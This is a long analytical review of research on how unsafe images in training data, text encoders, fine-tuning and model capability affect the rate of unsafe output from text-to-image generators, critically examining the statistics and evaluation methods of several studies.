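Repeated training runs give good evidence that the effect is not due to chance, which can make two models trained on identical data somewhat different. Friedrich and colleagues trained the 0% and 1.2% models five times each and generated five sets of test images from each one. The 0% models had unsafe rates from 11.4% to 20.1%, averaging 17.7%. The 1.2% models ranged from 20.6% to 22.9%, averaging 21.8%. The ranges do not overlap, and the averages are again 4.1 points apart.

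Some of these figures look wrong, though. For both models, the five rates for the first training run, one for each set of starting noise, are identical and in the same order as the five rates for the first set of starting noise, one for each training run. Independent measurements would rarely match like this, so a copying error is likely. The paper's estimate of how much variation comes from training and how much from generation would then be unreliable, but the gap between the two models would remain.

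### The fitted curve

Friedrich and colleagues summarise the results with a Hill function, a curve that pharmacologists use to relate the dose of a drug to its effect:

$$q(p)=q_0+\Delta q_{\max}\,\frac{p^{\,n}}{\mathrm{EC}_{50}^{\,n}+p^{\,n}}$$

Here $p$ is the contamination rate and $q_0$ is the unsafe rate without contamination, 16.6%. The largest possible increase, $\Delta q_{\max}$, is 10.6 points, so the curve levels off at about 27%. The fitted value of $\mathrm{EC}_{50}$, the contamination rate that produces half of this increase, is 1.2%. The fitted value of $n$, which sets the steepness, is 1.16.

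The fit's $R^2$ of 0.94 is weak evidence for the shape of the curve, because the seven models have only four different contamination rates and the function has four adjustable parameters. The curve can therefore pass through the average result at each rate, and it does, giving 16.6%, 21.9%, 25.5% and 26.3%. All of the remaining error is the spread between models with the same contamination rate. At the 1.2% rate, the results for the two smaller training sets raise the curve more than a percentage point above the result for the full-sized one.

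Friedrich and colleagues also count the last model in the table as a successful prediction, because they trained it after the other six. But one of those six had the same contamination rate, 9.6%, so the prediction only tested whether two models with the same rate would behave alike.

An extra model with 0.6% contamination provides a better test because the curve was not fitted to that rate. The curve predicts an unsafe rate 3.3 points higher than at 0%, and the measured difference was 2.7 points. This supports a steep rise at low contamination, though the evidence comes from only one model.

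Friedrich and colleagues infer that uncurated web data is already at the halfway point of the curve. But their figure of 1.2% unsafe images comes from AI-generated pictures, which probably reflect the filters and habits of the companies and users that produced them. LlavaGuard flagged a similar share of the *MONET* photographs, 0.9%, but those had already been filtered. Nobody has measured the curve for web images.

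### Is it really a 17-fold amplification?

The paper also describes a "17-fold amplification", from 1.2% unsafe images in the training data to 20.6% in the output. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the training data was a general collection of pictures, while 90% of the prompts used to produce the output were unsafe. With the safe prompts alone, 0.9% of the model's images were unsafe, a smaller share than in its training data.

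The model trained without unsafe images is an even clearer problem for the claim, because its unsafe rate was 16.6% and its amplification by this calculation would be infinite. The ratio also falls as contamination increases, to about 5 at 5% and less than 3 at 9.6%, even though the models become less safe.

The unsafe training images account for the 4.1-point increase, so removing them would eliminate about a fifth of the unsafe output in this test. To measure amplification properly, researchers could prompt the model with a random sample of training captions and compare the unsafe rate of the generated images with that of the originals.

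### Share, number or repetition

Friedrich and colleagues conclude from two comparisons in the experiment that the share of unsafe images in a training set matters and their number does not. In the first, models trained on 7.9 million and 1 million images, both with 1.2% contamination, had unsafe rates of 20.6% and 21.5%, although the larger set had eight times as many unsafe images. The difference is not statistically significant, but the test could have missed a true difference of up to about 2 points. In the second, the unsafe rate rose from 20.6% to 26.2% when the same 96,000 unsafe images made up 9.6% of a smaller set instead of 1.2% of a larger one.

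The model trained on 100,000 images is an exception. Its training set had the usual 1.2% of unsafe images, but its unsafe output rate was significantly higher, at 23.5%. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that such a small set lacks variety, which may harm the model in general. On one measure, its pictures were about twice as far from the reference images as the other models' pictures were.

When training length is fixed, a higher share of unsafe images also means that training uses unsafe images more often, as the fourth column of the table shows. The two models at 9.6% used each of the 96,000 unsafe images about 26 times on average, and their rates of unsafe output were almost identical, even though one had more than eight times as many safe images. The share of unsafe images or their repetition could explain this result equally well.

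To separate the effect of the share of unsafe images from the effect of repetition, Friedrich and colleagues trained the model with 0.6% contamination for twice as long. Its unsafe rate barely changed, from 18.4% after 100,000 steps to 18.8% after 200,000. By then it had trained on unsafe images about as often as the 1.2% model had at 100,000 steps, but its rate was still below that model's 20.0% on the same 4,000 prompts.

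However, the 1.2-point gap is small given that each rate has a sampling error of about 0.6 points. It also comes from a single training run, and the number of uses stayed near 300,000, far below the 2.5 million of the most contaminated models. Friedrich and colleagues therefore limit their claim to training of fixed length. Repetition could still matter for companies that train much longer on the same images.

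The unsafe rate can fall during training even as a model sees more unsafe images. In versions saved during training, the model with 1.2% contamination had a rate of 34% after 25,000 steps and 20% after 100,000, while the rate for the 0% model fell from about 34% to 16%. The high early rates may be partly false alarms, because partly trained models produce distorted images, which Friedrich and colleagues found elsewhere can trigger LlavaGuard. From 50,000 steps onward, models with more contamination had consistently higher rates.

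Filtering out the same fraction of unsafe images should therefore help about as much in a collection of 8 million images as in one of 1 million. It is unknown whether this holds for collections of billions.

### Which kinds of image matter most

Contamination affects some kinds of output much more than others. For the large training sets, the last three columns of the table below show the share of all 10,000 test images that LlavaGuard placed in each category.

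| Kind of image | Share of the 96,000 unsafe training images | Output at 0% | Output at 1.2% | Output at 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons or substance abuse | 37.5% | 2.92% | 3.72% | 3.68% |
| Nudity | 27.9% | 2.71% | 4.54% | 5.07% |
| Violence | 14.3% | 4.98% | 5.47% | 7.11% |
| Sexual content | 13.7% | 2.39% | 3.20% | 3.88% |
| Hate | 3.2% | 0.57% | 0.45% | 1.21% |
| Animal cruelty | 1.6% | 1.00% | 1.35% | 1.99% |
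| Disasters | 0.8% | 1.40% | 1.31% | 2.29% |
| Criminal planning | 0.7% | 0.36% | 0.40% | 0.53% |
| Self-harm | 0.2% | 0.23% | 0.18% | 0.60% |

Weapons are the largest group in the training data but account for only 0.8 points of the 4.1-point increase between 0% and 1.2%, while nudity accounts for 1.8. Relative to its share of the unsafe training images, nudity has about three times the effect of weapons.

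A category's share of the unsafe data is a fairly good guide to whether unsafe output in that category will rise, but a poor guide to how much. The four most common categories make up 93% of the unsafe images and accounted for 97% of the increase in unsafe output. Friedrich and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that a category's share does not predict its effect.

The results at 9.6% are harder to interpret because Friedrich and colleagues added about 81,000 copies of images from each category. Weapons images in the training data roughly tripled, from 36,000 to 117,000, but the output of weapons did not change. Self-harm images went from around 200 to more than 80,000, all copies of the same 200 or so pictures. The original shares in the second column therefore cannot explain the last column, and the small rise in self-harm output may reflect the lack of variety among the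 copies.

Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the categories differ because a model must have learned what a naked body looks like to draw one, but can make a hateful or humiliating picture by combining ordinary people and objects. Training images would then matter more for nudity than for hate. Across all seven models, the rates for nudity and sexual content do follow the contamination rate closely (rank correlation 0.96), while those for hate and self-harm do not. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment had so few distinct examples of self-harm that it could hardly have found a strong effect there.

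At 9.6% contamination, nudity, sexual content and violence account for 6.0 of the 9.8 points of additional unsafe output, so a developer with limited time would do best to filter these three first.

Filtering did not measurably reduce picture quality. Friedrich and colleagues generated 30,000 pictures per model from COCO captions and calculated the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). It was 28.1 for the model trained without unsafe images and 27.9 for the model trained with 1.2% unsafe images. Scores for prompt match and predicted human preference also barely changed. This is unsurprising when the filter removes only 1.2% of the images. COCO captions describe everyday scenes, so the test did not measure whether the filtered model had become worse at medical illustrations, classical nudes or war scenes.

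### Toxic images with toxic captions

Friedrich and colleagues varied the images but did not study the effect of toxic captions. Wang and colleagues had studied toxic captions in 2023 by training existing models further on 100,000 image-caption pairs. They made 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% or 10% of the pairs toxic and took the rest from COCO. In one version of the experiment, the toxic pairs had toxic images with clean captions for image generators, and clean images with toxic captions for image-to-text models. In the other version, both the image and the caption were toxic.

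Pairs in which both the text and the image were toxic did clearly more damage. When these pairs made up 5% of the data, Stable Diffusion's WInToRe score fell from 80.1 to 77.9 (a lower score means a more toxic model). That drop is slightly larger than the gap between the best and worst of the six image generators that Wang and colleagues had compared on toxic prompts. They suggest that such pairs teach a model to link toxic words directly to toxic pictures.

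The test may account for some of the difference. Wang and colleagues scored the image generators on toxic prompts, which resemble the captions in the pairs that were toxic on both sides. Such prompts would not necessarily show whether a model had learned to connect clean captions with toxic pictures. A model that had learned this might do worse on harmless prompts, which would matter more to ordinary users. The two versions also used different sets of toxic pictures, about 10,000 in one and 5,000 in the other.

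Stable Diffusion and GIT, an image-to-text model, were the most toxic of the six models in this experiment, but adding more toxic pairs changed them relatively little. The added pairs had a greater effect on the image generator LAFITE and the image-to-text models GRIT and CLIP-ViL. Wang and colleagues expected a larger drop in Stable Diffusion's score once toxic pairs exceeded 10%. Friedrich and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, since their model's unsafe rate had almost levelled off by that point, but they trained it from scratch and did not make the captions toxic.

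In web data, only a minority of unsafe image-caption pairs are toxic in both the image and the caption. In the LAION sample that Birhane and colleagues examined, about 94% of the unsafe pictures had captions that the language tool did not rate as hateful. Most unsafe web images therefore resemble the toxic pictures with clean captions that did less damage in Wang and colleagues' test. That test did not measure how such pairs affect output from harmless prompts.

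## Why filtered training data does not remove unsafe output

After Friedrich and colleagues removed every training picture that LlavaGuard flagged, 16.6% of the images the model generated in testing were still unsafe, a rate they call a floor. Nine out of ten test prompts asked for unsafe subjects, but the filtered training data supposedly contained no examples of them.

Released models show a similar pattern. Stable Diffusion 2.1 was trained on data filtered for sexual material. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) found that it still produced explicit images, though fewer than version 1.5. According to Freepik and Fal's *F Lite Model Card*, F-Lite was trained only on about 80 million safe-for-work images. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* prompted F-Lite and Stable Diffusion 3.5 with descriptions of people's looks, such as "a man with grey hair". Sixty women and non-binary people rated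 1,200 of the resulting images, and 22% contained explicit or sexualised content. That figure combines both models, so it is not F-Lite's own rate.

To find the cause, Friedrich and colleagues changed parts of their set-up and retrained the model. Each model below was trained only on pictures that passed its filter.

| Change to the set-up | Training images | Unsafe rate of output |
|---|---|---|
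| None (LlavaGuard as filter, T5-Gemma as text encoder) | 7.85 million | 16.6% |
| Four judges as filter | 6.69 million | 13.6% |
| Smaller set, LlavaGuard as filter | 769,000 | 15.3% |
| Smaller set, four judges as filter | 769,000 | 13.8% |
| Real photographs | 1.49 million | 23.1% |
| CLIP as text encoder | 7.85 million | 14.7% |
| SafeCLIP as text encoder | 7.85 million | 9.6% |
| Three times as many parameters | 7.85 million | 16.3% |

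### Unsafe images that the filter missed

LlavaGuard may have passed some unsafe pictures, so Friedrich and colleagues ran their three other classifiers on the 7.85 million pictures it passed. At least one classifier flagged 14.7% of them, mostly because LlamaGuard-3 is much stricter than the others. At least two flagged 1.0%, and all three flagged 0.1%. A new model trained only on pictures that all four classifiers passed had an unsafe rate of 13.6%.

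Friedrich and colleagues argue that 1.0% is far too little to explain the floor, but 1% of undetected unsafe pictures could well account for the 3 points that the stricter filter removed. In their main experiment, adding 1.2% of flagged pictures raised the unsafe rate by 4.1 points. The undetected pictures could not account for the remaining 13.6% unless all four classifiers overlook the same kinds of picture. The two smaller sets are a fairer comparison because they are the same size, and there the stricter filter lowered the rate by only 1.5 points.

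Filters also leave pictures that are only just safe, such as swimwear or a staged fight. A model that draws slightly more revealing or violent versions of these would produce unsafe images without being trained on any. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) showed in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* that diffusion models can go a little beyond their training data when drawing simple shapes. They trained small models on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels. The models could usually draw circles with radii up to 24 pixels, but failed from 27 pixels. Models might extend nudity or violence in the same way, though this is a guess. If they do, some of the unsafe output that remains after filtering comes from borderline pictures.

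### Synthetic and real training images

The floor on the unsafe rate might have been specific to synthetic data, since the training pictures came from other image generators. To test this, Friedrich and colleagues trained a model on the 1.49 million *MONET* photographs that LlavaGuard had rated safe. Its unsafe rate was 23.1%, higher than that of the model whose synthetic training set was 1.2% unsafe.

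This rules out synthetic data as the cause of the floor but does not explain the increase. Photographs may show a wider range of bodies, injuries and weapons than pictures from commercial generators, which often have filters. LlavaGuard may also be more likely to flag realistic pictures. There were also fewer photographs, and their captions were different. Training a model only on the photographs that all four classifiers rated safe would show how much of the 23.1% comes from unsafe photographs that LlavaGuard missed.

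### What the text encoder contributes

Filtering the generator's training pictures does not change the text encoder, which has already learned from other data what words such as "blood" and "naked" mean. Friedrich and colleagues replaced their encoder, T5-Gemma, with CLIP and then with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained to encode unsafe captions much like safe ones. The unsafe rate was 14.7% with CLIP and 9.6% with SafeCLIP.

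Friedrich and colleagues report a 42% reduction with SafeCLIP compared with T5-Gemma. Ordinary CLIP is a fairer baseline because it differs from SafeCLIP only in the safety training, and compared with it the reduction is about a third. The other three classifiers also measured lower rates with SafeCLIP than with CLIP: 3.9% against 7.7%, 11.1% against 17.2%, and 5.9% against 9.2%.

They then tested whether one feature of the encoding carried the unsafe content. Friedrich and colleagues averaged the encoder's vectors for 400 unsafe prompts and 400 safe ones, and took the difference between the two averages as an "unsafe direction" $d$. During generation, they removed this direction from each vector $e$:

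$$d=\bar e_{\text{unsafe}}-\bar e_{\text{safe}},\qquad e'=e-\frac{e\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert^2}\,d$$

The unsafe rate was 15.6% with the original encoding, 16.8% after removing the unsafe direction, and 15.4% after removing a random direction of the same size. These differences are within the margin of error.

The result shows only that no single direction of this kind carries the unsafe content. The 400 unsafe prompts covered subjects as different as nudity, animal cruelty and disasters, so their average may not represent any of them well. The encoder could still convey each subject differently, and the lower rate of unsafe output with SafeCLIP suggests that what the encoder conveys strongly affects that rate.

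A safer text encoder may change only the input to the image generator, leaving the generator just as able to draw unsafe images. *SafeText* (2025) altered only the text encoder of existing models, so that unsafe prompts produced very different encodings. This prevented harmful images, but the generator was unchanged and could presumably still draw them, even though the prompts no longer triggered it to do so.

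Changing the encoder can also make a model worse at following harmless prompts. In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested models with safety-trained encoders on TIFA, which uses questions about each picture to check whether it shows the right objects, numbers, colours and relationships. The original model scored 76.3. The safety method DES lowered the score to 71.6, with the largest loss on prompts about food, even though it slightly improved Fréchet inception distance. Another method lowered the score to 63.1.

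Yousaf and colleagues found that safety training moved the encodings of different harmless prompts closer together. Methods that moved them more, such as SafeCLIP, tended to lose more accuracy. This is a correlation, but the closer encodings could plausibly cause the loss, since a generator cannot draw two dogs for one prompt and three for another if both prompts have nearly the same encoding. Their own method, which keeps the encodings spread out, scored 75.4 and still blocked nearly all unsafe requests, so the loss is avoidable.

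These findings cast doubt on Friedrich and colleagues' view that SafeCLIP's safety training does not affect quality, because Friedrich and colleagues relied on the same kind of coarse measures. However, Yousaf and colleagues tested methods that change the encoder of a finished model, whereas Friedrich and colleagues trained their generator with SafeCLIP from the start, so it could adapt to the altered encodings. Testing their models with a measure such as TIFA would show whether the generator adapted.

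### Building unsafe scenes from safe parts

Friedrich and colleagues ruled out the filter, synthetic data and a single direction in the encoder as full explanations for unsafe output. They conclude that the generator composes unsafe scenes from parts it learned from safe pictures. For example, a model that has seen kitchen knives and frightened faces in separate harmless pictures could combine them into a threatening scene.

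Experiments with simple shapes show that diffusion models can combine properties in ways that were absent from their training data. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) used shapes that were circles or triangles, red or blue, and large or small. Models trained on only some of the eight combinations learned to draw others. This ability appeared quite suddenly during training, because a picture is correct only if all three properties are. If a model gets each property right 80% of the time, independently of the others, only 51% of its pictures are fully correct. At 95% per property, 86% are.

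Sethi and colleagues also found that models can often recombine what they have seen, but are unreliable beyond it. After training on three quarters of the 32 combinations of four shapes and eight colours, their models drew the remaining combinations correctly every time. But when models had to combine shapes with numbers of objects, they drew the right shape in only 10% of the new combinations. Models trained on pictures of two to seven circles were right only about half the time when asked for zero, one, eight or nine.

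Larger models may store the parts of a scene separately, which would make those parts easier to recombine. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) tested a text-to-image model on scenes that none of its training captions described, such as a cow jumping over a candlestick. The model's internal activity was much more similar for two animals than for an animal and a food, and the same was true of styles and actions.

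A picture can also be unsafe when everything in it is harmless separately. In *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 51 pairs of concepts that are harmless separately but together suggest something unsafe, such as drug use or religious hatred. FLUX.1 drew both concepts in more than 99% of its images and avoided the unsafe meaning in fewer than 2%. A filter that removes unsafe pictures from training data would keep pictures that show only one of the concepts. However, FLUX.1's training pictures may have included the combinations, so this experiment does not show where the model learned them.

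Removing one part of an unsafe combination from the training data altogether is more effective, but it also takes away more of the model's useful abilities. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev et al., 2025) describes an earlier model whose developers had removed all pictures of people. The developers could not get it to draw people, so it could not draw unsafe pictures of them either. In their own experiments, Creţu and colleagues tried to remove only pictures of children, but the best detector found 94% of them. The filtering made a harmless test combination harder to generate but not impossible, and it made the model worse at drawing related subjects such as playgrounds.

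Composition explains violence and hate better than nudity, because a model cannot assemble a nude body from ordinary objects. Even so, in one sample from Friedrich and colleagues' filtered model, nudity prompts caused 154 of the 609 failures, more than any other category, while violence prompts caused 129. The model may have learned about bodies from swimwear, paintings or pictures that the filter missed, or LlavaGuard may have flagged partial nudity.

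Friedrich and colleagues reached their conclusion by ruling out alternatives, which works only if they considered all of them. They did not test composition directly. One way to do so would be to remove every picture of a weapon from the training data, including the harmless ones, and see whether the model still draws armed violence. If it did not, the parts would matter as much as the unsafe scenes.

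### Could the judges be wrong?

False alarms are another possible explanation for the floor. The tests with stricter filters checked the training pictures, not the classifier's verdicts on the output, and Friedrich and colleagues report no human ratings of the generated images. A prompt for a violent scene might produce an angry face and a red stain, which the classifier could mistake for violence. The low rate on safe prompts, about 1%, does not rule this out because those prompts rarely produce borderline pictures.

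Distorted images can trigger LlavaGuard, but what the prompt asks for must also contribute to the floor. The same model generates the images for safe prompts, presumably with similar distortions, and LlavaGuard flags few of them. The models with CLIP and SafeCLIP also have nearly identical quality scores, but their unsafe rates differ by 5.1 points.

The other three classifiers also flagged at least 9% of the filtered model's images, so the result is unlikely to come from a fault specific to LlavaGuard, though all four could make similar mistakes on borderline images. If LlavaGuard wrongly flagged about 9% of harmless images, as Schramowski and colleagues' classifiers did, the true rate on unsafe prompts would be about 10% instead of 18.3%. The true rate would be zero only if every image LlavaGuard flagged were harmless, an error rate of about 18%. People could settle the question by rating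 a few hundred of the images.

### The role of chance

Some of the unsafe output that remains after filtering depends on the random starting noise. When Friedrich and colleagues generated 16 images per prompt, only 2% of prompts always gave an unsafe image, while 40% sometimes did and 57% never did. Blocking a fixed list of prompts would therefore either miss many unsafe images or block many safe ones.

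Chance is only part of the explanation. Overall, 15.6% of these images were unsafe. If every prompt had carried that same risk, only about 7% of prompts would have produced 16 images with none unsafe. Among the prompts that sometimes produced unsafe images, about a third of the images were unsafe, so requesting four images with such a prompt gives roughly an 80% chance of at least one unsafe image.

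Some of the prompts that never produced an unsafe image probably still carry a small risk. A prompt that produces an unsafe image 4% of the time has about an even chance of producing none in 16 attempts. The 57% figure is therefore likely to overestimate the share of prompts that are safe with this model.

The unsafe rate also varies by chance between training runs. Across the five repeated runs without flagged pictures, the average unsafe rate ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%, but those results appear to contain a copying error, so the spread is uncertain. In a separate check on 4,000 prompts, two runs without flagged pictures both had an unsafe rate of 15.6%.

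If the wider spread is real, it weakens some of the comparisons in the table, which rest on single training runs. The results for the four-judge filter and ordinary CLIP fall within the range of the individual tests, 11.4% to 20.1%, so they could be due to chance. The results for real photographs and SafeCLIP fall outside that range.

### Fine-tuning on safe pictures

Developers usually fine-tune a model before release, which means training it further on a smaller set of selected pictures. Friedrich and colleagues did this with the 3,097 pictures still available from Alchemist, a collection of attractive captioned pictures. All four classifiers had rated every picture safe. The unsafe rate of the model trained without flagged pictures still rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, about the same as that of the model whose original training data was 5% unsafe.

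The three large models trained with unsafe pictures also became less safe, by 4.4 to 6.0 points. After fine-tuning, the large model with the cleanest training data was still safer than the one with the most contaminated data, but the gap had shrunk from 9.8 to 6.9 points.

The first fine-tuning run was extremely long for such a small collection, using each picture about 1,650 times. A run one twentieth as long raised the rate by the same 8.7 points, so excessive repetition is not the main cause. With the SafeCLIP encoder, the rate rose by 9.4 points, from 9.2% to 18.6%, though SafeCLIP kept most of its advantage. Because fine-tuning had a similar effect with both encoders, Friedrich and colleagues place the cause in the generator.

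They suggest that fine-tuning made the model more capable and its pictures more realistic. It might now clearly draw unsafe requests that it previously drew too poorly for a judge to recognise. This is plausible but untested. Comparing how well people recognise the requested scene before and after fine-tuning would help test it.

*Safety Alignment Backfires* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) and *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) report that concepts suppressed in a finished model can sometimes return when the model is trained further, even on harmless pictures. Kim and colleagues argue that the additional training reverses the suppression. That cannot explain the increase here, because Friedrich and colleagues filtered the data before training and never suppressed anything in the model.

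The attractiveness of the pictures may also matter. In Abdel Magid and colleagues' experiments, tuning images to score higher on PickScore raised the share that was unsafe for work by as much as 25 percentage points, depending on the generator. *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (2025) found that a method for avoiding explicit content also lowered the scores from a model that predicts how people rate a picture's beauty, and suggests that this model may favour explicit images. A collection of beautiful pictures could therefore contain many glamorous poses and a lot of bare skin even if each picture is safe. If this explains the increase after fine-tuning, the increase should be mainly in nudity and sexual content, but Friedrich and colleagues report only the total.

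Alchemist also consists of real images, whereas the models had learned from synthetic ones. This switch could explain much of the increase, because training on real photographs from the start produced an unsafe rate of 23.1%, close to the 25.3% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the same model on 3,000 ordinary safe photographs, and separately on 3,000 attractive synthetic images, would distinguish the effect of realism from that of beauty.

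## Why models that understand prompts better produce more unsafe images

Newer image generators tend to produce more unsafe images than older ones when the prompts ask for unsafe subjects. Friedrich and colleagues ran their test prompts on 17 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) released between October 2022 and early 2026. The unsafe rate rose by about 6 percentage points a year, or roughly 20 points over the period. The rank correlation between release date and unsafe rate was 0.58, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.015), though some newer models had lower unsafe rates than some older ones.

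More capable models may produce more unsafe images because they follow prompts more closely, so a request for violence gives recognisable violence. Newer models also make more realistic pictures, which classifiers may flag more often. Greater realism could explain why fine-tuning on safe, attractive photographs raised the unsafe rate too. Developers may have filtered their training data less carefully as their collections grew, and their safety policies differ in scope. The 17 models differ in all these ways at once, so the trend alone does not show which differences caused it.

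Among the categories of unsafe content, hate and self-harm rose most steeply, while nudity stayed flat. Friedrich and colleagues think this is because developers filter out nudity but leave most other unsafe material in place. But growing capability could produce the same pattern if early models could already draw naked bodies but not more complicated scenes.

### More capable models, more kinds of unsafe picture

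In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight open models on 6,432 unsafe prompts, which they had reworded to make the meaning clear. They generated two images per prompt and counted the prompt as successful if at least one image showed the requested unsafe content. The table gives the share of successful prompts for each model, from least to most capable.

| Model | All 14 categories | Explicit pornography | Blood | Drugs | Theft |
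|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 79.0% | 97.6% | 67.6% | 74.1% | 72.7% |
| PixArt | 77.4% | 20.8% | 91.2% | 82.9% | 86.4% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 82.0% | 70.7% | 82.3% | 80.7% | 84.9% |
| FLUX | 88.9% | 95.5% | 86.3% | 91.1% | 87.9% |
| CogView4 | 88.1% | 76.0% | 87.8% | 98.0% | 85.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 92.3% | 83.4% | 92.7% | 98.7% | 90.9% |
| Janus-Pro | 88.8% | 97.4% | 87.4% | 96.8% | 93.2% |
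| HiDream | 90.3% | 78.1% | 94.6% | 99.4% | 95.5% |

The rank correlation between capability and the overall rate is 0.81. The overall rate includes four categories for copyright and politics, which are not toxic content. Excluding them raises the correlation to 0.90.

Explicit pornography is an exception to the trend, since the oldest model produces it at the highest rate. The rates do rise for subjects such as theft, where an image has to show the right relationship between people and objects. This fits the capability explanation, but results from PixArt also support the curation explanation. PixArt rarely produced explicit pornography but produced images of blood more than 90% of the time, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that developers worry about pornography and neglect other subjects.

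Zhang and colleagues kept only prompts that had produced the intended content with Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, which raises the rates for those two models. CogView4, Janus-Pro and HiDream were not used to select the prompts, but their overall rates are still higher than those of the three weakest models.

### Unified models against diffusion models

Leng and colleagues tested the effect of prompt understanding more directly by comparing five unified multimodal models (BAGEL, Janus, Janus Pro, TokenFlow and VILA-U) with two diffusion models (Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its faster version, Turbo). A unified model contains a language model, so it should interpret a complicated prompt better than a diffusion model with a separate text encoder.

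Each model generated ten images for each of the 1,184 unsafe prompts, for a total of 82,880 images across all models. Leng and colleagues switched off all external filters to measure the models themselves. OpenAI's Moderation API, a service that detects unsafe content, then labelled every image. A prompt's unsafe score is the share of its ten images that the service labelled unsafe.

The diffusion models scored lower than the unified models on all five sets of prompts. The gap was especially clear on the long versions of the 30 template prompts, where Turbo averaged 0.20 and Large averaged 0.28, while the unified models ranged from 0.30 for TokenFlow to 0.61 for Janus Pro.

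With only 30 prompts, the difference between 0.28 and 0.30 means little. The order also depends on the classifier. When Leng and colleagues used a second one, Turbo scored 0.34 and Large 0.38 on the long prompts, while Janus scored only 0.31. FLUX.1-schnell, a diffusion model they added later, scored 0.35. The two groups therefore overlap, although BAGEL and Janus Pro still scored above 0.6, well above every diffusion model.

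Leng and colleagues first suspected that the language model inside a unified model might elaborate on a prompt and make it more toxic. They had three of the models rephrase the long prompts and scored the results with the Perspective API. Average toxicity fell from 0.37 to between 0.12 and 0.25, so they rejected this explanation. The test is not conclusive, because rephrasing a prompt on request may differ from what happens inside the model during image generation, and the Perspective API scores only the wording.

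### Damaged images count as safe

Leng and colleagues then noticed that many of the diffusion models' images consisted of black patches and meaningless shapes, or showed fragments of text instead of a scene. To measure how common this was, they picked 50 posts with complex language from their 4chan set and wrote a harmless version of each, replacing the unsafe words but keeping the sentence structure. Every model generated ten images for each of the 100 prompts, and people marked the images with these defects.

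| Model | Damaged images, harmless versions | Damaged images, unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 75.5% | 80.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Janus | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| TokenFlow | 4.5% | 0% |
| BAGEL | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| VILA-U | 0% | 0% |
| Janus Pro | 0% | 0% |

The Moderation API labelled 99.4% of the damaged images from unsafe prompts as safe. A diffusion model can therefore get a low unsafe score by failing to draw anything. The harmless versions of the prompts caused about as much damage as the originals, so the cause is probably the sentence structure rather than the offensive words.

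Given a forum post that complained in vulgar slang about a filthy place, the diffusion models drew the literal words, while the unified models, Janus and VILA-U, drew dirty, run-down surroundings. The unified models understood the slang, but a picture of a dilapidated street is not toxic. Leng and colleagues present this example as a safety risk, though understanding slang becomes a risk only when the thing described is harmful to show.

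The effect was even stronger in Chinese. When Leng and colleagues translated the 30 long prompts, both diffusion models had an unsafe score of exactly zero because their images were damaged or unrelated to the prompt. VILA-U scored 0.24, Janus Pro 0.20 and Janus 0.18. Leng and colleagues describe these scores as high, but Janus Pro's is only a third of its English score. Janus Pro may understand Chinese less well, in which case part of that drop also comes from failing to follow the prompt.

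### What a fair comparison has to report

If a judge labels every damaged image as safe, the measured unsafe rate $q$ depends on two things:

$$q=(1-d)\,u$$

Here $d$ is the share of images that are damaged and $u$ is the unsafe rate among the intelligible ones. Suppose a model generates 100 images, of which 80 are damaged and 14 are unsafe. Its raw unsafe rate is 14%. Only 20 of the images are intelligible, and 14 of those are unsafe, so the rate among intelligible images is 70%. A second model with no damaged images and 50 unsafe ones has a rate of 50% on both measures. It looks much worse than the first model on the raw rate but better on the rate among intelligible images.

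The same calculation gives a rough correction for the forum posts. The first column below shows the second classifier's unsafe rates on all 500 posts, and the last column shows those rates divided by the share of intelligible images.

| Model | Raw unsafe rate | Intelligible images | Estimated unsafe rate among intelligible images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1.2% | 20% | 6% |
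| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 7.6% | 34% | 22% |
| BAGEL | 10.6% | 95.5% | 11% |
| Janus | 10.7% | 95.5% | 11% |
| Janus Pro | 14.1% | 100% | 14% |
| TokenFlow | 8.0% | 100% | 8% |
| VILA-U | 38.7% | 100% | 39% |

The correction moves Turbo from the second-lowest rate to the second-highest. Only VILA-U clearly remains worse than both diffusion models. The correction is probably too large, because Leng and colleagues measured damage on 50 posts selected for complex language, and the other posts may cause less damage. The calculation also assumes that the second classifier treats damaged images as safe, as the Moderation API does.

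A fair comparison should therefore report the raw unsafe rate, the share of damaged images and the unsafe rate among intelligible images. The raw rate best shows how often people will encounter unsafe images, since a damaged image shows them nothing harmful. The rate among intelligible images is better for judging whether a model avoids unsafe content or merely fails to draw it. This rate can still mislead if most intelligible images come from simpler prompts, so the best test would compare models only on prompts they can all draw.

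Image damage does not always lower the measured rate of unsafe images. Distorted images can trigger LlavaGuard, although it never flagged the pure noise that Friedrich and colleagues' models produced early in training. Researchers would need to check how their own judge handles each kind of damage.

### The gap on clearly worded prompts

Many of the prompts Leng and colleagues used are hard to read. Zhang and colleagues calculated the perplexity of several prompt sets. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, and it is high for jumbled wording. It was 2,511 for the set with the Lexica and template prompts and 2,587 for I2P, but only 86 for their own reworded prompts. On those clearer prompts, the unified model Janus-Pro produced unsafe images at almost the same overall rate as FLUX and at a lower rate than Stable Diffusion 3.

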